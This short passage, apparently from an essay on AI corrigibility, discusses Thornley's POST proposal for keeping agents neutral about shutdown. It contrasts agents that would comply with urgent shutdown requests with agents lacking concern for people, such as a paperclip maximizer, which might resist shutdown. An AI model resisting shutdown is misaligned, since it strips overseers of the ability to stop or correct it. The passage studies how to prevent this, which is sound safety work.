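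He also thinks that an agent with some concern for people would take an urgent request to shut down as evidence that carrying on is dangerous, and so would comply. Thornley designed POST for agents that lack this concern, such as one that wants only paperclips. The amount of performance worth giving up for neutrality therefore depends largely on how likely designers are to build such an agent by mistake.
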